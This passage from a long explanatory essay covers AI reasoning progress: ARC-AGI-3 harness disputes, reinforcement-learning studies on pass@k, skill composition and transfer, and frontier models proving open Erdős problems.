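ARC Prize originally refused to count scores from any harness that users had adapted to the games. A team at Duke University had shown the problem with such scores when the harness it developed on three of the public games did not reliably help on the others. The harness let a model run Python code to look up and analyse its earlier moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it.

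Some people thought the test was unfair to models. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that one critic accused ARC Prize of designing the scoring to produce low results. Chollet answered that when a model succeeds only inside an elaborate harness, the intelligence belongs to the people who built the harness.

OpenAI raised a better objection in July, in Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Bigio and Sanders examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness kept the moves and some brief notes, but deleted the oldest of these once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

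Bigio and Sanders changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it wrote a sixth as much. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons needed a standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the argument then turned to whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features that Claude's interface had. If it had, the July comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may have partly measured differences between the interfaces.

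Chollet's answer to the earlier critics doesn't work well against this objection. The Duke harness contained its designers' ideas about how to approach the games, whereas OpenAI's settings, which the company uses in its ordinary products, contain no such strategies. A person taking the test also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets any model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer has built, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them at each level of reasoning effort:

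| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum reasoning effort without the adapter. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game. Using the adapter also cost less, because the model did not have to keep working out the same things.

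Many early reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did too. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize's list of results has since added several models with scores at or near the maximum, including 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00 for GPT-6.2, all in November. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result.

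The two harnesses also provide a small test of Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace learning. Under the Standard harness, Astra kept forgetting its earlier work and had only its notes to go on. It did fairly well, but it did far better with a fuller record. So its notes left out much of what it had worked out, as Byrnes would expect. Yet the model could keep what it needed for one game, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has reported that its weights changed as it did so.

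### How Astra plays

ARC Prize studied recordings of Astra's games and found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in a particular order, using notation it invented while playing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an earlier case, in which Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

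In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route. It then added programs for fighting, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. People once had to build this kind of program search around a model, but here the model built the tools itself.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Once leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient for longer, because it assumed that even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. Astra was less cost-efficient than people, however. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340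 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the reliance on language models, was impressed. He had argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he felt vindicated that an OpenAI product had built them. But he said nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks outside the games.

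### Practice on similar games

If laboratories trained their models on large numbers of similar games, the models' results would be weaker evidence that they can work out new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this. ARC Prize tries to report only systems whose developers have not specially prepared them for the test, but it cannot directly check what a company's training data contained, and any laboratory could use the public games as templates for similar ones.

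In ARC Prize's results for the autumn of 2026, three models scored between 78 and 84 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but on the games Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 per cent, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81 and Inkling 2 Small 2.55. This gives some reason to doubt that the puzzle scores reflect a general ability to work out new rules, since one might then expect the game scores to be closer together. Differences in the harness could explain some of the gap, and the games also demand exploration and long memory, which the puzzles don't.

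Other evidence suggests that practice is not the whole explanation. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and preparing the Duke harness for particular games helped it little elsewhere. There is no known evidence like the colour codes for Astra. Its solutions also look like general methods, since writing a simulator and searching for a route in it would work for many other problems. However, a model could learn to do this by practising on thousands of invented games, which is how DeepMind's AdA learned to experiment with hidden rules.

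Practice of this kind would weaken Chollet's claim about the test more than it would weaken the special-case view. A model that learns from many games how to approach a new one has learned a general procedure, as that view predicts. It would still be unclear how widely the procedure applies, because the near-perfect scores show only that it works on small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win.

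The results refute a strong form of the difference view, the claim that a language model can't discover the rules and purpose of something it has never seen. Chollet came close to this view in 2024, at least for models that don't reason before they answer. By his standard from spring 2026, the rise in scores was real progress towards AGI.

The games are a weaker test of Byrnes's position. He had already granted that models might match what people can do in a minute, and the median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, so each game requires only a few minutes of learning from a person. Later levels build on earlier ones, but only for a handful of steps, and then the player starts an unrelated game. The games also rely on ideas that a four-year-old has. A solver has to combine these ideas in new ways but never has to form a concept as unfamiliar as eigenvectors were before Cayley.

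ARC Prize similarly limits its claims about Astra. It called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have predictable rules and fixed goals, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

Models will probably score low on a new test at first, as they have before, but this alone will not prove much, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. It would be fairer to choose tasks without first checking whether models fail at them, and then to try them on models that finished training before the format became public.

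## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Any training that laboratories did on invented games was a small part of a much larger programme. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they give a model mathematics problems with known answers, programming jobs that come with tests, and many other tasks whose results a program can check, and they reward it for success. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that laboratories in 2026 were betting that a model that learned to do millions of such tasks, in thousands of different environments, would acquire general problem-solving skills, such as how to keep making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. According to Patel, these skills would have to be general enough that the model, if dropped into Texas politics in 1948, would give better advice than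 Lyndon Johnson on how to win the Senate seat.

In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Patel asked Dario Amodei for the case for this bet, and Amodei answered that the same thing had already happened in pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 mostly on fiction, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. It trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages, and the model began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. He thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this history, starting with mathematics competitions, then adding code, and now many other tasks. In his view the environments don't have to cover every skill, just as pretraining text doesn't have to contain every sentence.

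GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The regression experiments do, and they support him, since networks learned a general procedure only when the training rules were numerous and widely spread. But pretraining got nearly all its breadth from text that people had already written for their own reasons, whereas someone has to build each new environment for reinforcement learning.

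Patel wondered why companies pay to teach models to use Slack if agents will soon be able to learn such things as they work. He also raised an objection he associates with the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, that a machine with the core of human learning would not need custom-built environments to master Excel. Amodei agreed it is a real puzzle that models need trillions of words when people don't. He suggested that training does part of what evolution did for people. He was about 90 per cent confident of getting a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his main technical doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said that models were already carrying skills over from checkable tasks to these, but gave no measurements.

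### How the training works

Training starts from a base model, which has usually had only pretraining. The model receives a problem x and writes several complete solutions, y₁, y₂ and so on, which differ because the program picks each token partly at random. A checker gives each solution a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a common method called GRPO, the program compares each solution with the others for the same problem. Leaving out some refinements, the weights then change in proportion to

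Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log P(yᵢ | x),

where r̄ is the average reward for the group, and ∇log P(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make solution yᵢ more probable.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes every token of the correct solutions more probable, including any useless steps, because the reward depends only on the final answer. The updated model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of updates.

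If all eight solutions are wrong, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt will get at least one success in eight about 15 per cent of the time. With a chance of one in a million, it would need about 125,000 groups of eight to get one success. The problems that most need a new way of reasoning almost never produce a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this lack of reward as the reason ordinary training stalls at the limit of what the base model can do.

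AlphaZero, one of Byrnes's examples of a real learner, avoided this difficulty at Go by playing against itself. One side won every game, even when both were playing at random. Its opponent also improved at the same rate, which kept the games at a suitable level. A language model trained on a fixed list of mathematics problems has no such opponent.

### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out whether training has given a model a new ability, researchers need to know what the base model could already do given many attempts. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Levine and colleagues used pass@100 for talkie.

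A hypothetical base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent. Training turns it into a model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, so both scores become 60 per cent. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts per problem. By 256 attempts, the base model has solved nearly all the problems, including some that the trained model can no longer solve.

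*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in real models. It compares models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

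With so many attempts, a model might reach the correct number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems that the models had solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

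On a competition test, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. When they made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the base model could still solve more problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

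They got a different result from distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had. So a network of that size could learn more than the base model already contained. But DeepSeek-R1's own skill came partly from reinforcement learning, and this experiment can't show whether that training created the skill or brought out what a much larger base model already had.

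Even if the training only selects among behaviours the base model already has, the laboratories' bet could still succeed. For example, a base model occasionally checks its work, and training can make it do so regularly, which might help with problems in every subject. On the special-case view, this would be training the model to use general procedures it already had from pretraining.

### Short steps and long problems

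Whether training improves an old ability or adds a new one also depends on how long the problems are. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If training on shorter problems raises the chance to 95 per cent per step, the model will solve the long problem 21 per cent of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

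Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand a model's reasoning boundaries. Both groups used models pretrained on text that nobody can fully search, so it is hard to say what the base models had already learned.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by inventing all the data. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on arithmetic word problems about things like animals in zoos, each taking 2 to 10 operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

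Training raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of up to 10 operations, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the base model could occasionally solve problems of 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on these raised pass@128 both for them and for problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gain was as large as 42 per cent. Starting with the longest problems worked much less well, presumably because the model seldom earned a reward.

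Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides studied different levels of difficulty. The mathematics and programming tests that showed no gain cover subjects common in pretraining text, while the studies that reported gains used artificial tasks that are rare in it. They recommend training a model on problems that it fails on the first attempt but solves when given many, and choosing new ones as it improves. DeepMind's AdA benefited from a similar policy, in which its training program selected the games on which it could still improve most.

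This seems the best explanation of the conflict, and it suggests how training can move beyond the base model in stages. The same study also found that this process can start only if pretraining has covered the subject enough. In a second experiment, the pretraining data contained many problems about one setting, while a second setting appeared only in simple two-step examples or not at all. Half the problems in the later reinforcement learning came from the second setting. If that setting had made up 0.1 per cent or less of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve problems about it. With 1 per cent, it learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, so even a subject that makes up a small share of the data may need a fairly large amount of text.

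An extra stage of ordinary prediction training, on problems near the limit of the model's ability, also helped. Models given this stage before reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than models given only reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine familiar steps into long solutions, but that the model has to learn the steps themselves through other training.

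### Choosing a strategy and inventing one

A long solution made of familiar steps may still follow a familiar plan. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to a plan it had not been taught. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where counting past 10 returns to 0, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on remembered sums.

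Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. Others give the operations and the result, and ask for the starting number. For example, someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. Working backwards, the solver subtracts 1 from 3 to get 2, then subtracts 3 to get −1, which is 10 on this clock. Working forwards, the solver calls the unknown x, adds to get x + 3 and then x + 4, and has to solve x + 4 = 3. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second.

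The researchers took Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and taught one copy only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third a random mixture of the two. All three solved about 80 per cent of problems with up to five operations. The researchers then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The copy taught both methods learned to match the method to the problem, and solved at least 95 per cent of both the problems suited to forward reasoning and those suited to backward reasoning. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60 per cent overall and the backward-only copy at about 50. These two copies improved on the problems that suited their method but made essentially no progress on the others.

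The forward-only copy did not find the method of working backwards, even though correct answers would have earned it a reward. The method was close to what it already did, since working backwards means applying the opposite operations to the final number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any of their experiments. They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among a model's existing strategies and improves them, and that improvement requires harder problems than before.

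They also varied the mix of the two kinds of problem. The share of forward solutions closely followed the share of problems that suited them, so a method could become much more common without being new. They suggest this may explain why models such as DeepSeek-R1 began to backtrack and correct themselves so often during training.

However, the model was very small, and the training lasted at most 1,000 updates and penalized the model for moving far from its starting point. When Yue and colleagues added a weaker penalty of this kind to their own training, pass@128 fell a good deal. These results are therefore better evidence of what reinforcement learning usually does than of what it could ever do.

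### Learning to combine skills

Someone who knows two methods may solve a new problem by combining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. They used simple functions on strings of letters, which make it easy to control what a model has practised. For example, if f reverses a string and g adds an x to the end, then f(g(abc)) is xcba, while g(f(abc)) is cbax, so the model has to apply the functions in the right order and keep track of the intermediate result.

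Later studies have found similar effects. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of these functions and reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations, including longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary checkable problems in pairs, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on pairs also helped with chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69 per cent of these chains, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. These are averages for single attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains occasionally.

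Practice on separate skills is much less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. The models often solved more than 69 per cent of the problems on each skill but almost always failed to combine the two. The regression network that could fit lines and waves but not their sums had the same weakness. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, the models' accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

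So combining seems to be a skill that models must practise and can then extend beyond the combinations they practised. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how far it extends using Countdown, a task in which a player must reach a target number from a given set of numbers. With 25, 4 and 3, for instance, a player can make 103 as 25 × 4 + 3. Reinforcement learning improved performance on larger sets of numbers and on forms of expression not seen in training. But models learned evenly divided calculations such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and they still struggled when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

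These results lend some support to the special-case view, because a frozen model can apply a general way of combining skills to new cases. They also show that this ability depends heavily on the training data containing the right kind of practice. The models already had the skills they needed to combine, and in most of these experiments the problem stated the order in which to use them. A researcher, however, has to decide which ideas to combine, and sometimes needs an idea that isn't yet available.

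### Tasks that nobody can replay

The laboratories' bet also depends on skills carrying over to subjects that reinforcement learning doesn't cover. Patel thinks the slow progress in computer use is a warning. A program can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website or submitted a tax return, but models have improved at these tasks more slowly than at mathematics and programming. He thinks this is because a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. In programming, a laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of unfinished software and learn from the differences between their attempts. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Engineers have to build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other services instead, which takes a lot of work.

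Patel expects models to build these imitations themselves once they can program well enough, which could solve the problem of learning to use computers. He is more worried about tasks such as starting a business, winning a court case or running for office. The result may take years, and nobody can restart the world to see what a different action would have led to. People learn such tasks from a small amount of messy experience, but models learn so little from each attempt in training that he thinks they may not master these tasks without replays.

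Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary software, had risen from perhaps 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in about fifteen months, which makes progress in computer use look less slow. But he also said that computer use was still holding back deployment. If general problem-solving skill transferred easily, training in mathematics and code should also have made models good at computer use. The delay suggests that the skill transfers only partly, although Patel mentions other possible causes. Pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.

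Patel finds another warning in Amodei's remark that models may get worse on long texts if they trained on shorter ones. He infers that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, and asks how a model trained on office tasks would then build a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about an engineering problem with memory. Zhang and colleagues did find that training on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems of 15 to 20, but that is a far smaller step than going from office tasks to building a company.

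One speculative solution is for a model to build its own simulation of a job and practise in it, which Patel calls dreaming. A program called EfficientZero already does this for Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each real step. An election is much harder to simulate, and the model would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

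### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more pessimistic about transfer. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

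He wanted to explain why models that did so well on difficult tests had so little economic effect at the time. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that researchers choose training environments with the published tests in mind, and that scores therefore rise faster than general ability. His suspicion resembles the worry about practice on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI, but applies to the whole range of tests.

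Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. If the student had years of varied experience, pretraining might provide the same thing. Sutskever answered that such a student has "it", which doesn't explain the difference. His better argument was about evolution. Inherited knowledge may explain why people learn to walk or see so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't explain why people learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since these are recent inventions. He infers that people have a better way of learning. Byrnes makes a similar argument using farming and rockets as examples.

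Sutskever was judging from experience and offered no measurement of his claim. He was also talking about the models of 2025, and newer models have far surpassed some of those on tests of unfamiliar games. But those gains don't refute him if developers can get them by giving models more practice on similar material. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same small amount of experience in one field and then compare how much they improve in another.

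### Measured transfer between tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a model to work out rules and measured how far that practice carried over. The model saw three examples of a task and wrote a general rule and a procedure, without seeing the question the rule would be used to answer. A second, frozen model then used the rule to answer the question, and the first model's reward depended mainly on whether the answer was right. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection.

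The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, with a simpler method that used an equal amount of computation. In this method, the model learned to answer new questions from examples without writing a rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and the last two tests require commonsense and logical reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Trained to write rules | Trained to answer from examples |
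|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen BIG-Bench tasks | 53.3 | 63.0 | 28.7 |
| MATH-500 | 63.1 | 76.2 | 16.8 |
| StrategyQA | 70.0 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
| ReClor | 83.6 | 86.6 | 72.0 |

Training the model to find rules improved every score, including the one for mathematics. The other training also covered many tasks, but it made the model worse at all four tests. Training on varied tasks is therefore not enough by itself, because a model can learn bad habits from them as easily as good ones. The mathematics score may have collapsed because the model had learned to answer without working through the problem first.

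Removing one of the three examples also changed the meaning of the rule much less after training than before. A trained model with 4 billion weights wrote more useful rules for unseen tasks than an untrained one with 32 billion. When Wang and colleagues let the trained model skip the rule and answer directly from examples, it scored 55.6 per cent on unseen tasks, so only a small part of the improvement remained.

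The gain came from combining reinforcement learning with an earlier stage in which the researchers trained the model to imitate rules from a teacher. With imitation only, the model scored 40.0 per cent on unseen tasks, which was worse than with no training. With reinforcement learning only, it scored 55.0 per cent, less than two points above its starting score. With both, it scored 63.0 per cent. As in the experiments with clock arithmetic and word problems, the rewards were most useful when earlier training had given the model something to improve.

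## Open problems in mathematics and research

Laboratories can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem because somebody already knows the answer. If nobody knows the answer, the model cannot have stored it, so an unsolved problem is a strong test of whether a model can work something out. In 2026, models began to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

One weakness of the test is that an "unsolved" problem may have a published solution that few people noticed. *AI and Math State of the Art* describes an example from October 2025, when Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 of them on a website. GPT-5 had usefully retrieved ten existing papers that contained the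 solutions, rather than solving the problems itself. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

A new solution can also consist of known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum from copying a published solution to combining published techniques in a way that counts as real research. They add that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea. The special-case view predicts solutions that combine known methods. Such solutions would do less to answer Byrnes, who asks for new concepts.

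Tao also complained that companies announce their successes without their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a test to deal with these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026. He chose difficult ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

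The conjectures had no known solutions to check answers against, so the model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could write notes, run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it had no internet access. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

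A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's budget was accidentally too large because its prices were not yet public and the program calculated its spending at a cheaper model's rates. Astra solved a third problem in this run, but the solution cost $405 at its true prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

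They then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000, it solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
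| 126: primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks for sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previously known construction reduced the largest number to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

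The repeated solutions are good evidence that Astra was not recalling an overlooked paper. Its four proofs of problem 126 appear to use three different arguments. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers grows at least as fast as log n. Astra's three arguments raised this lower bound to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model recalling a single paper would have been more likely to produce the same argument each time.

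The score of 3 per cent may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of those lines went into proving an earlier theorem that the 18-page version could cite. The results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October.

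### The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 has the shortest explanation of the five. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. For graphs with 12 points and trees with 5, the limit is 18 edges. Three separate groups of four points, with every pair in a group joined, reach that limit and contain no tree with 5 points. If the conjecture is true, every graph with 12 points and 19 edges contains all such trees. Mathematicians could easily prove this for graphs with more than twice the limit, which here means at least 37 edges, and had proved the full conjecture for many special kinds of tree.

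Astra's proof starts by listing the points in some order, v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and choosing a position j such that an edge joins v₁ to vⱼ. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this. Either end of an edge can come first, the other end can go in any of the n − 1 later positions, and the remaining points can fill the gaps in (n − 2)! ways. The proof then shows that, for any tree T with k points,

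2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!,

where C(T) counts the choices in which the points v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T with its root at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, and the inequality simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain T.

The difficult part is the inequality, which Astra proved by induction from smaller trees. For a path, which is a tree without branches, the induction can start with two points. Every choice contains such a path, because it needs only v₁ and vⱼ. To add a point, we start with the choices that contain a path of a given length starting at v₁. For each ordering, we discard the choice with the earliest j, which loses at most n! choices in total. In the remaining choices, the path was complete before position j, so it doesn't use vⱼ. Swapping v₁ and vⱼ puts vⱼ at the front of the list, and the edge between them extends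 the path by one point. Different choices remain different after the swap, so each added point loses at most n! choices, and all but at most (k − 2)n! choices contain a path of k points. Trees with branches need a longer argument, because the branches must not overlap.

Much of this was familiar. Students of combinatorics learn early to count the same thing in two ways. Averaging over every possible order is also an old method, and David Lubell used it in 1966 to give a very short proof of a theorem about families of sets. Erdős and Tibor Gallai proved the result for paths in 1959. The general inequality appears to be new, since anyone who had it could have finished the proof of a famous conjecture in one line. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five proofs.

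On the special-case view, one would expect a proof like this, with stored techniques in a new arrangement. However, orderings do not appear in the conjecture, so Astra had to choose what to count. Unlike the models in most experiments on combining skills, it had to find the combination itself, and it did so with fixed weights. It did not need to create enough new concepts for a whole subject, and the definitions used in the proof fit in a paragraph.

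### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has announced many more solutions from its own tests. In May 2026 one of its models disproved the unit-distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, in the 18-page proof mentioned above. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for mathematics. Ten more results followed in August, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

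Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the October release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by argument rather than searching for an object that a computer could test.

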